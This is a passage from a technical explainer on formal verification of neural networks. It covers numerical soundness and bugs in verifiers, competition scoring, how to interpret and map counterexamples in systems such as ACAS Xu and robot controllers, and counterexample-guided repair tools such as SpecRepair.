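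The more reliable remedies are computationally demanding or restrictive. A verifier can round every bound outwards so that its answer also covers the rounding in the deployed network, but the proof then applies only to the arithmetic assumed in it, and changing the convolution method may invalidate it. Alternatively, developers can restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, large enough that the software can round away every numerical error. The verifier and the network then compute the same thing.

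### Bugs in verifiers

Some false proofs have causes other than rounding. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on networks with known counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs and to classify the surrounding inputs correctly. They kept the 206 counterexamples that strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find.

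The planted inputs were hard to find because they lay very close to correctly classified ones. On one network, where each coordinate could change by up to 0.5, the average distance to a correct classification was 0.00026.

Three verifiers reported proofs of properties that had planted counterexamples. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, "proved" all nine such properties on a network with average pooling, which replaces small patches of an image with their averages. Both tools compute bounds with a shared library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps. When they did, the library gave wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed it.

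The 2023 version of Marabou, another verifier, gave false proofs for 19 of 20 properties on two vision transformers and for all ten on a network with a different activation function. Its developers suspected a problem in the connection to an external solver but had not found the cause. Marabou's errors on transformers also affected the 2023 competition, where it reported every instance of one benchmark as proved. No other tool found a counterexample for that benchmark, so nothing in the results contradicted Marabou's.

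For engineers working on their own networks, bugs like these are probably a bigger concern than deliberate attacks. A second verifier is a useful check on a proof only if it doesn't share code with the first. Agreement between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would not have revealed the pooling bug.

Verifying the deployed program instead of a model of it would remove part of this gap. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests whether general software verifiers can do this. It uses the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), to show how a model can differ from the program. In exact arithmetic SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does.

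The same effect appears in arithmetic with only three significant digits, where an input of 9.94 gives 9.94/10.9, or 0.912, while the larger input 9.96 gives 9.96/11.0, or 0.905. A verifier that models exact arithmetic could therefore prove that a network's output always rises with its input, and the deployed code could still violate this property. The paper's test programs have been part of SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, since its 2026 edition.

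### How the competition checks answers

In VNN-COMP, a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150, so one error cancels fifteen correct results. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. The organizers recompute the network's output from the counterexample's input and ignore the output the tool recorded.

In 2025 they scored the results twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth. The number of wrong answers changed considerably:

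| Tool | Wrong, no tolerance | Wrong, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

Each tool lost exactly as many accepted proofs as it gained wrong answers, so every new error was a claimed proof that a near-violation had overturned. The increases for NeuralSAT (12) and CORA (18) also match the number of false proofs each gave on the competition's SoundnessBench instances. Those errors probably depend on counterexamples at the limit of numerical precision, so they are weaker evidence of faulty verifiers than the pooling bug is.

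Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that a tolerance on the input set is a mistake because it changes the problem being verified. In the toy example, one tool could correctly prove the property for inputs from 0 to 0.5 while another returned x = 0.5000008 as a counterexample, and a tolerant check would have to accept both answers.

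The 2026 competition rules require the input to satisfy the property's constraints exactly. The organizers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, on a CPU. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and counts against any tool that reported a proof. If the output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also has rounding errors, so the rule makes borderline verdicts repeatable but not necessarily mathematically correct.

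Wrong answers remained common for some tools. In the regular track, NeuralSAT had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, about one in 29 of its answers, and nnenum had 58. α,β-CROWN had one, alongside 3,164 correct answers. PyRAT, whose developers say it accounts for floating-point error, had none. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, much as counterexamples can be checked now.

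### Is the network wrong, the property wrong, or the input impossible?

Once replay confirms a counterexample, the engineer has to decide whether the network is wrong, the property forbids correct behaviour, or the input never occurs in use. A Collins Aerospace benchmark is a realistic setting for the first two cases. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from a series of sensor readings. The figures in the next two examples are invented.

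Suppose a property requires that a network's estimate of a component's remaining life not rise if the vibration readings go up by 10% and nothing else changes. In the counterexample, the estimate rises from 120 to 135 flight hours. Maintenance records contain components with readings like these, so the input can occur, and engineers agree that more vibration doesn't make a part last longer. The network is wrong, and the next step is to repair or retrain it. This judgement is much firmer when there is an independent reference to check against, such as the lookup table that the ACAS Xu networks approximate.

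Suppose another property requires the estimate to change by at most ten hours when the vibration readings change by up to 40%. The verifier finds an input with readings 40% higher and an estimate 30 hours lower. But a part that vibrates that much more may have less life left. If the records show shorter lives for such parts, the network is right and the property is wrong. Retraining on this counterexample would teach the network to ignore wear, so the engineer should instead revise the property to cover a smaller change in the readings or allow a larger drop in the estimate.

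The robustness properties in Collins range from 5% to 40%, covering both modest noise and larger changes. ACAS Xu property 2 is a milder case of the same problem, since most of its violations were judged acceptable in the original study.

The third case is common when the input set is a box, which gives every input its own range. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier recognizes indoor objects when a camera moves by a tiny amount, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Only one number changes, the camera's position or angle, but the property lets all 5,376 values in the image vary independently within their ranges.

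Suppose moving the camera from one end of its range to the other brightens one pixel from 0.30 to 0.32 and darkens a second from 0.60 to 0.58. A box that bounds each pixel separately also contains the image in which the first is 0.32 and the second is 0.60, which no camera position produces. If the verifier returns that image, the engineer can generate images at a thousand positions across the range and run the classifier on each. If it classifies them all correctly, the counterexample is probably an artifact of the box.

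When a counterexample is an impossible image, the remedy is to narrow the input set and verify again, since the narrower set may still contain other violations. Dividing the camera's range into short sections gives smaller boxes with fewer impossible images. Another approach is to put a model of how the images change in front of the classifier. The benchmark on distribution shift does this with a second network that generates slanted versions of a digit, and the verifier searches over that network's settings. Every counterexample is then an image the generator can produce, but the engineer still has to judge whether the generator's images are realistic.

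It's usually best to ask whether an input can occur before asking what the right output would be, because nobody may know the right output for an impossible input. Whether an input can occur depends on the application. For example, Property 2 covers ownship speeds of at least 1,145 feet per second (about 780 miles per hour), which a slow drone would not reach in practice. Ruling out an input requires evidence, such as a physical limit or a check that rejects such inputs before they reach the network. The input's absence from the test data isn't enough, because sensors fail and attackers choose unusual inputs.

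By this sorting, 318 of the 1,082 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found in the regular track of the 2025 competition could point to a real failure, and each of those would still need the same checks. Most of the 1,082 came from safeNLP, which represents each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. Its properties cover the smallest box around several rewordings of a sentence, and there may be no sentence at the point where the classifier fails. Another 117 came from synthetic networks or randomly chosen output limits, where a violation doesn't indicate a fault that anyone would want to fix.

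## Acting on counterexamples without changing the weights

An engineer who has confirmed a counterexample and decided that the network is at fault doesn't have to change the network. They can instead accept the failure, block the inputs that cause it, pass those inputs to a different program, or deploy another network that doesn't fail on them. Each of these choices depends on which other inputs cause the same failure, and a single counterexample doesn't show that.

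### From one point to a map

An engineer can look for more counterexamples by excluding the known one and running the verifier again. Excluding only that point achieves little. For example, if the toy network must output at most 0.5 for inputs between −0.6 and 0.4, and x = −0.6 is excluded, the verifier can return x = −0.5999. The engineer has to exclude a small box around each counterexample, and if the network has several inputs, the list of boxes can get very long before the verifier proves that no counterexamples remain outside them.

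Cutting up the input set is more systematic:

1. Ask the verifier whether the property holds on the whole set.
2. If it returns a counterexample, cut the set into smaller boxes and check each one.
3. Set aside every box that has a proof, and keep cutting the others down to a chosen minimum size.
4. Add up the volume of the smallest boxes that still contain a counterexample.

In the toy case, repeatedly halving the input range until the boxes are 1/16 wide leaves the stretch from −0.6 to −0.475 on the map, or 12.5% of the range. The true share is 10%, and two more halvings bring the estimate down to 10.9%. The estimate is never too low, because a box with even one counterexample counts in full and every box outside the map is proven to contain none.

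In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020) mapped failures this way for ACAS sXu, a relative of ACAS Xu for small drones. They trained 50 networks on a prototype lookup table with 121 million states. The networks take up 792 kilobytes, compared with about 2 gigabytes for the table, and choose the same advisory as the table in 94.4% of the states.

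To check the space between the table's points, the researchers grouped neighbouring points with the same advisory into boxes. They used the verifier Marabou to test whether the network gave a different advisory anywhere in a box. If it did, they cut the box into four and tested each part, stopping when each side was 5% of that input's full range.

They sampled about 1% of the boxes for 45 of the networks, 36,375 boxes in all, and the median box took three seconds to check. Every network had counterexamples, so a pass-or-fail test would have rejected all 45. Measuring the volume on which each network behaved correctly was more useful. The median network gave the expected advisory on 99.66% of the volume checked, 41 networks were above 95%, and the worst was at 67%.

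The percentages measure volume, not probability, so they don't reflect how often aircraft fly through a failing region. A tiny region matters a lot if aircraft are often in it, while a large one may not matter at all. The boxes also leave out the strips where the table switches from one advisory to another, so the percentages don't cover errors there.

A five-dimensional map can't be viewed directly, so engineers plot two inputs and hold the other three fixed. For collision avoidance, the plot usually puts the ownship at the centre and colours each possible intruder position by the network's advisory. Katz and colleagues drew such a plot for ACAS Xu from sampled inputs, and Irfan and colleagues could also mark the unproved boxes on theirs. In one slice, a large region that should have been clear of conflict contained a few small patches with other advisories.

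The position of a patch is a clue to its cause. A patch at the edge of an alert zone suggests that the network's boundary is slightly misplaced, while an isolated patch in the middle of a clear zone is harder to explain.

### Whether the system recovers

The ACAS sXu networks run once a second, so a wrong advisory may do no harm if the next few correct it. The simplest way to check is to run a simulation from the counterexample. But this covers only one starting point, and the intruder may behave differently in another encounter.

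Irfan and colleagues used reachability analysis, which covers all starting points at once:

1. Divide all possible encounters into small cells and mark those where an encounter can begin.
2. For each marked cell, use a verifier to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in it.
3. For each of those advisories, work out which cells the aircraft could be in one second later, and mark them too.
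4. Repeat until a marked cell contains a near collision or the set of marked cells stops changing.

A near collision means the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when they lose vertical separation. The analysis was inconclusive with 6.9 million cells because large cells overstate where the aircraft can go. With 34.6 million cells, it proved that the network never allows a near collision, as long as the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate and the intruder doesn't turn.

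The researchers then relaxed the assumption about turning. The table gives the horizontal separation the analysis could guarantee. The lookup table is the one the networks learned from.

| Allowed turn-rate error (degrees per second) | Networks | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 ft | 781 ft |
| 0.1 | 819 ft | 410 ft |
| 0.2 | 475 ft | 280 ft |

So, at least by this measure, networks with known counterexamples were safer than the table they imitate, which is a good reason not to treat every counterexample as a danger. But the margin for error is small. At 0.2 degrees per second, compared with 1.5 for a weak turn, the analysis could no longer rule out a near collision for either system, though one may still be impossible because the analysis overestimates. The proof also assumes that the ownship flies at 186 feet per second and the intruder at 142, so counterexamples at other speeds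 still need an explanation.

### Failures that take several decisions

Some failures appear only over a series of decisions, none of which is wrong on its own. Aurora, for example, is a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its inputs measure the effects of its last few decisions, such as the share of packets lost and how long packets took to arrive. Its output raises, keeps or lowers the sending rate. If the connection is excellent, keeping the rate steady for one step is fine, but keeping it steady forever leaves capacity unused.

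*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak et al., 2021) introduced whiRL, a tool that checks such properties. To examine k decisions in a row, whiRL gives a verifier k linked copies of the network. The copies are easy to link because Aurora's inputs are a sliding window. Each step drops the oldest set of statistics, adds a new one and leaves the rest unchanged. The query grows with k, so long sequences quickly become too hard to verify.

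A counterexample from whiRL is a whole run, with every input and decision, that an engineer can replay step by step. The tool found specific violations of basic requirements in Aurora, in a video-streaming controller and in a job scheduler for computer clusters, and it confirmed that other requirements held. But the original version searched only a limited number of steps from the starting state, so it couldn't prove that there were no violations beyond that limit.

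Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added k-induction, which can prove properties for runs of any length. Suppose Aurora must eventually raise its rate whenever excellent conditions persist. With k = 2, the verifier searches for two consecutive decisions under excellent conditions where Aurora does not raise the rate either time. If there are none, Aurora raises the rate at least once in every two decisions under those conditions, so the property holds for runs of any length. If there is such a pair, it shows only a short delay, so the tool tries k = 3.

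A counterexample to a k-induction query isn't always a counterexample to the property. It may show a delay that would soon have ended, or it may begin in a state that the system never reaches. Aurora is a congestion controller and should recover from any state, so the researchers treat every state as a possible starting point. This rules out the second case.

Engineers also have to check the verifier's model of the network connection. If the model lets conditions change in ways that no real connection would, the run is unrealistic. When the run is realistic, a small rule outside the neural network may be enough. A rule that stops Aurora from lowering its sending rate when there is no packet loss and delays are near the minimum would directly enforce one of the properties in the study.

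### Choosing among trained controllers

Training the same network repeatedly gives different weights each time, so a developer can train many candidates and discard those with counterexamples. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) tests this on controllers for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Each controller has nine inputs (seven laser distance readings, and the direction and distance of the target) and two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units. It chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right.

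The researchers trained 780 controllers with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Each controller reached the target in at least 96% of training runs, so success rate was little help in choosing between them.

They then checked six properties of each controller. Three prohibited collisions in which the robot moves forward into an obstacle straight ahead, or ahead and slightly to one side, when it has room to turn. The other three prohibited endless loops in which the robot alternates between left and right turns or spins in one direction. Because the controller always makes the same decision from the same readings, a robot that returns to an earlier position in such a loop never leaves it.

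The researchers made the loops easier to verify by setting the angle between neighbouring sensors to 30 degrees, the same as the robot's turning angle. After each turn, six of the seven readings shift by one place and only one is new.

| | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers trained | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Could collide | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Could alternate left and right forever | 260 | 145 | 214 |
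| Share of completed spin checks that found an endless spin | 44.8% | 30.7% | 12.4% |

Of the 780 controllers, 778 violated at least one property. The two that passed were both trained with PPO. The verifier also helped choose between them, because it showed that one was much more cautious and needed twice as much room before it would move forward. The researchers also ran flawed controllers on a real robot and confirmed that they misbehaved.

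A gradient attack would have been a poor substitute for the verifier. It found 1,421 collision violations, while the verifier found 2,126. In 705 of the 919 collision checks where the attack found nothing, the controller could collide. The verifier finished every collision check, usually within seconds, so the two surviving controllers are proven to satisfy the three collision properties. However, the study compared the verifier only with gradient attacks, and sampling might have found some of the violations they missed on these nine-input networks.

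Counterexamples can eliminate candidates, but proofs are needed to justify deploying a survivor. Selection also needs a large pool. If the developers had checked only 100 of these controllers, picked at random, they would have had about a 24% chance of including at least one of the two survivors.

The researchers had saved each controller at five stages of training, and they used the verification results to count how often a later version lost a property that an earlier one had satisfied. For the two spin properties, this happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO. A developer using DDQN should therefore verify several saved versions rather than assume the last one is best.

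### Accepting failures or handing them to the table

The developers of ACAS Xu did no formal repair after the 2017 study. They accepted the property 2 violations and planned to retrain the network that violated property 8.

Property 2 probably fails so often because of the lookup table the networks were trained to copy. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey et al., 2021) reports that the table adds about 4,000 to the clear-of-conflict score when the previous advisory was a turn. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so this penalty discourages it from switching its advice back and forth. The penalty can also give clear of conflict the highest score, which property 2 forbids. If so, the networks were copying the table correctly, and the property conflicted with the system's design.

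Damour and colleagues therefore dropped hand-written properties and required the network to agree with the table. They designed a hybrid system that uses the network wherever agreement is proved and the table everywhere else:

1. Divide the input set into boxes whose corners are points in the table.
2. For each box, list the advisories that the table gives there.
3. Use verifiers to check whether the network can give any advisory that isn't on the list. A fast, incomplete tool called DeepPoly handles the easy boxes, and complete verifiers check the rest.
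4. Store the boxes that fail, along with the matching part of the table, on the aircraft.

In flight, a small program checks whether the current encounter lies in a failed box. If it does, the system uses the table; otherwise, it uses the network.

The team tested the design on 304,000 boxes, which cover encounters at equal altitude with both aircraft at fixed speeds. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes per network, and the complete verifiers took two to three days. For a network of the original ACAS Xu design, the list of failed boxes took up 974 kilobytes. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 40,000 boxes, or 13% of the total. The lists for two networks with other shapes took up only about 4 kilobytes each, or roughly 170 boxes, so mapping the failures also helped the team choose a network.

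They trained the networks on the whole table and encouraged overfitting, which developers normally avoid because it makes a network worse on new data. Here the table defines correct behaviour, so matching it very closely isn't a problem.

The hybrid system depends more on proofs than on counterexamples, because it must use the table for any box where the verifier finds a violation or runs out of time. A simpler guard that rejects dangerous inputs also depends more on proofs. In the toy case, blocking only x = −0.6 is useless, but blocking everything below −0.475 works because the verifier has proved the property on all the remaining inputs.

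Both approaches need something to take over when the network is switched off. Amir and colleagues note that such guards are good at preventing unwanted actions but sometimes less suited to specifying what the system should do instead. ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case because the table has an answer for every encounter.

The hybrid design's guarantee also covers only agreement with the table, which isn't the same as avoiding collisions. The checks covered one pair of speeds, which the team considers the worst case most of the time. In *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, team member Pagetti (2022) lists a simulator and experiments with pruning and quantization among the later work. Pruning, which removes weights, and quantization both change what a network computes, so every box would need checking again. In a later talk, Pagetti (2023) still presented the table as the backup.

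Comparing the networks with the table no longer requires research software. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* is a step-by-step example of the same kind of check in a commercial toolbox.

### What simulation found in TaxiNet

The best-documented industrial case of using counterexamples to debug a network without changing its weights did not use a complete verifier. It involved TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline while it taxis. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position relative to the line from a camera image. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), the network has 24 layers, five of them convolutional. Some layers use a curved activation function instead of ReLU, so methods that split on whether each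 unit is on or off don't apply directly.

Checking a property of the network's output alone would also miss the main risk. According to the same study, TaxiNet's outputs are scaled to stay within a safe range, but a series of wrong estimates can still bring the aircraft to an unsafe position.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used the VerifAI toolkit to search for failures in simulation. VerifAI varies the conditions of a simulated environment and looks for runs that break a stated requirement, in this case staying close to the centreline. The search found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the line or even left the runway.

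The researchers then sorted the failures into cases and ran tests to confirm the cause of each. This is much easier with simulated conditions than with raw pixels. For example, if an aircraft fails only at certain times of day, an engineer can test that directly.

Finally, they retrained the network using the results, which eliminated several of the failure cases and improved the system's overall performance. This suggests that debugging doesn't require exact search, since a falsifier was enough to get from a failing input to a better network. However, the falsifier couldn't show that few failures remained, and the result still depended on how well the simulator matched a real runway.

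## Retraining on counterexamples

Retraining on failures, as with TaxiNet, can end with a proof if a complete verifier checks the retrained network and every counterexample it returns goes back into training. This counterexample-guided loop has five steps:

1. Search the property's input set for a counterexample, usually with a fast falsifier.
2. Add the counterexample to the training material.
3. Resume training from the current weights until the network gives an allowed output on every counterexample found so far.
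4. Search again, and go back to step 2 if the search finds another counterexample.
5. Once the falsifier finds nothing, run a complete verifier. Stop if it returns a proof, and go back to step 2 if it returns a counterexample.

The guarantee comes entirely from the last step. Until then the network has only passed a test on a finite list of inputs.

The earliest example that Boetius and colleagues list is by Pulina and Tacchella (2010), who added counterexamples to the training set. Boetius and colleagues credit Goldberger and colleagues (2020) with introducing the loop as an algorithm in roughly its present form. The 2020 paper also introduced minimal modification, a method that uses a verifier to compute the new weights.

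Simply adding a counterexample to the training set causes two problems. First, a training example needs a correct output, and the property often doesn't supply one. Property 2 of ACAS Xu requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score, but it doesn't specify what the five scores should be. Second, one extra example among 100,000 has almost no influence on training, so the network may still violate the property at that input.

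### The penalized loss

SpecRepair, the tool that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues built, solves both problems by adding a penalty to the original training loss. The new loss is

λ′(θ) = λ(θ) + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −f(xᵢ))

Here θ is the network's weights, λ is the original loss, xᵢ is the i-th counterexample, f is the satisfaction function computed on the network's output, and μᵢ is the penalty weight for xᵢ. The penalty is zero if the network satisfies the property at xᵢ and grows with the size of the violation, so training does not require knowing the correct output at xᵢ.

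Every penalty weight starts at 1. After each round of training, SpecRepair doubles the weight of any counterexample on which the network still violates the specification, then trains again. When the network satisfies the specification on all known counterexamples, SpecRepair stops training and searches for new ones.

The toy network that computes the absolute value of x illustrates the rule. Suppose its output must be at most 0.5 for inputs between 0 and 1, and training can change only w, the output weight on the first hidden unit, which starts at 1. For positive inputs, the output is w·x. Suppose the original loss is 2(w − 1)², which is smallest at the starting weight. The worst counterexample is x = 1, and the penalized loss is 2(w − 1)² + μ · max(0, w − 0.5).

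With μ = 1, the loss is lowest at w = 0.75. The output at x = 1 is then 0.75, which is still too high. Doubling μ to 2 moves the minimum to w = 0.5, where the property holds, and doubling it again would leave the minimum there. With a squared penalty, w would get closer to 0.5 as μ grew but would never reach it.

This repair also has a side effect. The output at x = 0.3 was 0.3, which the property allowed, and it is now 0.15.

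The choice of counterexample matters too. If the search had returned x = 0.8 instead of x = 1, training would have stopped at w = 0.625, where the output at 0.8 is 0.5. The output at x = 1 would still be 0.625, so the loop would need another round. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that repairs succeeded more often when they used the counterexample with the lowest value of f the search could reach, instead of stopping at the first negative value. Of the three global optimization methods they compared for the search, differential evolution was the fastest, but they chose SHGO, which found the worst violations and needed few runs of the network.

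If the original training data are unavailable, as with ACAS Xu, SpecRepair samples inputs at random and labels them with the original network's outputs.

### SpecRepair against three other tools

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with three earlier tools:

- nRepair uses a verifier to find counterexamples and sends the violating inputs to a copy of the network with modified weights. It then verifies the combination and repeats the process. It doesn't support convolutional layers.
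- DL2 builds logical constraints into the training loss but gives no guarantee that the trained network satisfies them.
- Minimal modification is the verifier-based method of Goldberger and colleagues.

They checked every result with the same verifier, ERAN, and allowed three hours per attempt. The accuracy column covers only successful repairs. It shows agreement with the original network for ACAS Xu and ordinary test accuracy for the other two benchmarks.

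| Benchmark | Tool | Repaired | Median accuracy after repair | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (36 cases) | SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| | nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| | DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| | Minimal modification | 0 | – | 10,832 s |
| MNIST digits (100 cases) | SpecRepair | 100 | 96.0% | 164 s |
| | nRepair | 84 | 97.3% | 36 s |
| | DL2 | 10 | 91.9% | 18,839 s |
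| CIFAR-10 photographs (100 cases) | SpecRepair | 88 | 69.6% | 4,270 s |
| | DL2 | 100 | 61.8% | 26,724 s |

DL2's times are totals over five runs with different settings, which is why some exceed three hours. Its poor results on ACAS Xu may be only weak evidence against the idea behind it, since the researchers attribute them to a loss function built into DL2's code and to the lack of a sensible stopping rule.

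On ACAS Xu, nRepair repaired one more network than SpecRepair and was much faster, but its repaired networks changed about one advisory in eight. Their median average error in the scores was 1,996, compared with 0.1 for SpecRepair. For scale, property 1 limits the clear-of-conflict score to 1,500. The researchers explain that nRepair tries to preserve only the chosen advisory, not the scores. The score changes matter if other software uses the scores or an engineer wants to verify a property that refers to them.

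SpecRepair repaired 28 of the 33 property 2 cases, and nRepair repaired 29. No tool repaired any of the other three cases, which were property 7, property 8, and a combination of five properties on the network that violates property 8. So the tools fixed only violations that the original study had accepted, not the more serious violation of property 8.

The median also doesn't show one serious failure. Of SpecRepair's 28 repaired networks, 27 agreed with the original on at least 98% of inputs, but N2,7 agreed on only 14.5%, even though its scores had changed by an average of just 0.15. The network probably gives two advisories nearly equal scores over most of its input range, so a small change in scores changes which one it selects.

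On ACAS Xu, SpecRepair spent far longer on verification than on the other steps. The median was 6.5 seconds for finding counterexamples, 13 seconds for retraining, and 265 seconds for verification. (This breakdown gives a median total of 300 seconds, not the 573 in the main results.) On MNIST, retraining took 161 seconds, while finding counterexamples and verification together took less than 3 seconds.

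### The price of a repaired image

The MNIST network had five hidden layers of 100 units and a test accuracy of 97.8%. Its developers had already trained it with a method designed to make robustness provable. Each case required the network to classify one image correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.03.

SpecRepair's median accuracy after repairing a single image was 96.0%, a loss of 1.8 percentage points. In the worst case it lost 28.5 points, while nRepair lost about 38. SpecRepair's median accuracy was 93.1% after repairing ten images together and 93.5% after repairing 25, so the loss doesn't grow in proportion to the number of images. SpecRepair repaired all ten groups of ten images and three of the four groups of 25. nRepair repaired none of the groups.

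On CIFAR-10, accuracy unexpectedly rose, from 58.6% for the original network to a median of 69.6% for the versions SpecRepair repaired. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues don't explain the increase, but the likely cause is that the original network was undertrained. SpecRepair resumes training on the original data, so the network keeps learning to classify photographs while it learns to satisfy the property.

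DL2's detailed results support this explanation. Accuracy also rose, usually most when the constraint had the smallest weight. For the first image, accuracy was 64.7% with the smallest weight and 60.4% with the largest. The gain therefore seems to come from ordinary training, and the constraint reduces it.

A fair baseline would be the same network trained for the same extra time without counterexamples. The repaired network might well be less accurate than that baseline. The published figures don't measure how much accuracy the network lost through repair on CIFAR-10, and they aren't evidence that repair improves a network.

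### Whether the loop ends

Each round of the loop removes the known counterexamples, but new ones may appear elsewhere. Boetius and colleagues asked whether the loop is guaranteed to end. They treated repair as a robust optimization problem, which has infinitely many constraints. The loop replaces these with a finite list and adds to it whenever the verifier finds a violation.

If each round of retraining finds the best weights for the current list of counterexamples and the loop ends, the result is the best possible repair. Any network that satisfies the property everywhere also satisfies it on the list, so no fully repaired network can be better than the best network for the list alone. Real training rarely finds the best weights, so this guarantee rarely applies.

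Whether the loop has to end depends on the model, the input set, and the counterexamples that the verifier returns:

| Model | Input set | Counterexample returned | Guaranteed to end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded, with flat sides | Worst violation | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid unit | Box | Worst violation, at a corner | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst violation | Unknown |
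| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst violation | No |
| Any, even a linear model | Bounded | Any violation | No |

For linear models, the loop provably ends. If f is linear in the input, its lowest value over a box is always at a corner, so the worst violation is too. After retraining, the model satisfies the property at every corner on the list. If the verifier then returns one of those corners again as the worst point, the property must hold everywhere, and the loop ends. This has to happen eventually because a box has finitely many corners.

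The theorem guarantees that the loop ends, but not that it ends quickly, because the number of corners can be huge. Five inputs give 32 corners, while the 784 pixels of an MNIST image give about 10²³⁶.

The argument fails for neural networks because the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the input set and can move whenever the weights change. This leaves open the most important case, neural networks with bounded inputs, which includes ACAS Xu and image robustness.

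With unbounded inputs, the loop can run forever. Boetius and colleagues give an example with one weight θ and two outputs, max(0, −θ) and max(0, θ − x), which must add up to at least 1 for every real number x. Training also minimises the first output, which favours θ ≥ 0. If θ = 1, both outputs are zero at x = 1, which is a counterexample. Raising θ to 2 fixes that input but leaves a counterexample at x = 2, and the same thing happens in every later round. Setting θ = −1 would satisfy the property for every x, but each round moves θ further from that value.

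### A loop that never gets past one half

The last row of the table matters most in practice, because most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Boetius and colleagues prove the result with a model that has one weight, θ, and computes θ − x. The output must be zero or more for every x between 0 and 1, so the property holds only if θ is at least 1. Training keeps θ as close to zero as the counterexamples allow, so each round raises it just enough to remove the latest one.

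Suppose θ starts at 0 and the verifier returns x = 1/6. The output there is −1/6, so retraining raises θ to 1/6. The next counterexample is 1/4, and retraining raises θ to that value. The counterexamples continue with 3/10, 1/3, 5/14 and so on, and the one in round N is 1/2 − 1/(N + 2). Each input is a genuine counterexample when the verifier returns it, but the loop runs forever, with θ staying below 1/2 and never approaching the value it needs.

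An optimal verifier would return x = 1 in the first round. Retraining would raise θ to 1, and the next check would prove the property.

The example relies on the verifier making an unhelpful choice every time and on retraining stopping exactly at the limit. A small margin fixes the problem. Suppose retraining must leave the output at 0.0001 or more on every known counterexample, the margin that Boetius and colleagues used with SpecRepair. Each new counterexample must then be more than 0.0001 above the previous one, so there can be at most 10,000 of them between 0 and 1.

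Similar reasoning applies to a neural network with bounded inputs if each round of retraining succeeds and the satisfaction function never becomes steeper than some fixed limit. Each new counterexample must then be at least a certain distance from all the earlier ones, and a bounded set has room for only finitely many such points. But ordinary retraining doesn't limit the steepness, and with hundreds of input dimensions the bound on the number of rounds is too large to be useful in practice.

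### Why quick searches repaired faster

Boetius and colleagues then tested whether the choice of verifier matters in practice. They modified ERAN so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or search for the worst one, and used both versions with the retraining method from SpecRepair, which Boetius helped develop. The tests included property 2 on 34 ACAS Xu networks and a small MNIST network that had to become robust on 25 images at a time.

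The early-exit version repaired all 34 ACAS Xu networks within three hours each, and the optimal version repaired 28. The early-exit version also succeeded in all 50 MNIST cases, and the optimal version in 96% of them. The optimal version usually needed fewer rounds, as the theory suggests, but each round took longer, so it was usually slower overall. The repaired networks were about equally accurate, with a median agreement on ACAS Xu of 99.6% for the optimal version and 99.5% for the early-exit version.

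Some failed repairs ran out of time, and in others retraining couldn't remove the counterexamples already found. None showed signs of an endless loop. About one in ten repairs failed on a small network that predicts whether two particles will collide, whichever verifier the researchers used.

The result of 34 out of 34 is also better than any tool's in the earlier comparison. Boetius and colleagues attribute this to improvements in how their software interacts with the verifier, so some of the earlier failures were engineering problems rather than flaws in the method.

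Falsifiers can speed up the loop further. Another experiment used a gradient attack, a form of PGD with ten random starts, to search for counterexamples and ran the early-exit verifier only when the attack found none. On MNIST, this was the fastest method in 70% of cases, and the early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26%. The attack found counterexamples about ten times faster than the verifier, and some of them were worse violations.

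On ACAS Xu, where the gradient attack had failed, the researchers used SpecRepair's global search instead. The search was much faster than the verifier, but the whole repair was only slightly faster because it sometimes took more rounds or left a network that took the verifier longer to check. N2,7 is again the exception on accuracy. After the repair that started with the global search, the network agreed with the original on 14.5% of inputs, as before, compared with 99.5% after the repair that used only the verifier's counterexamples.

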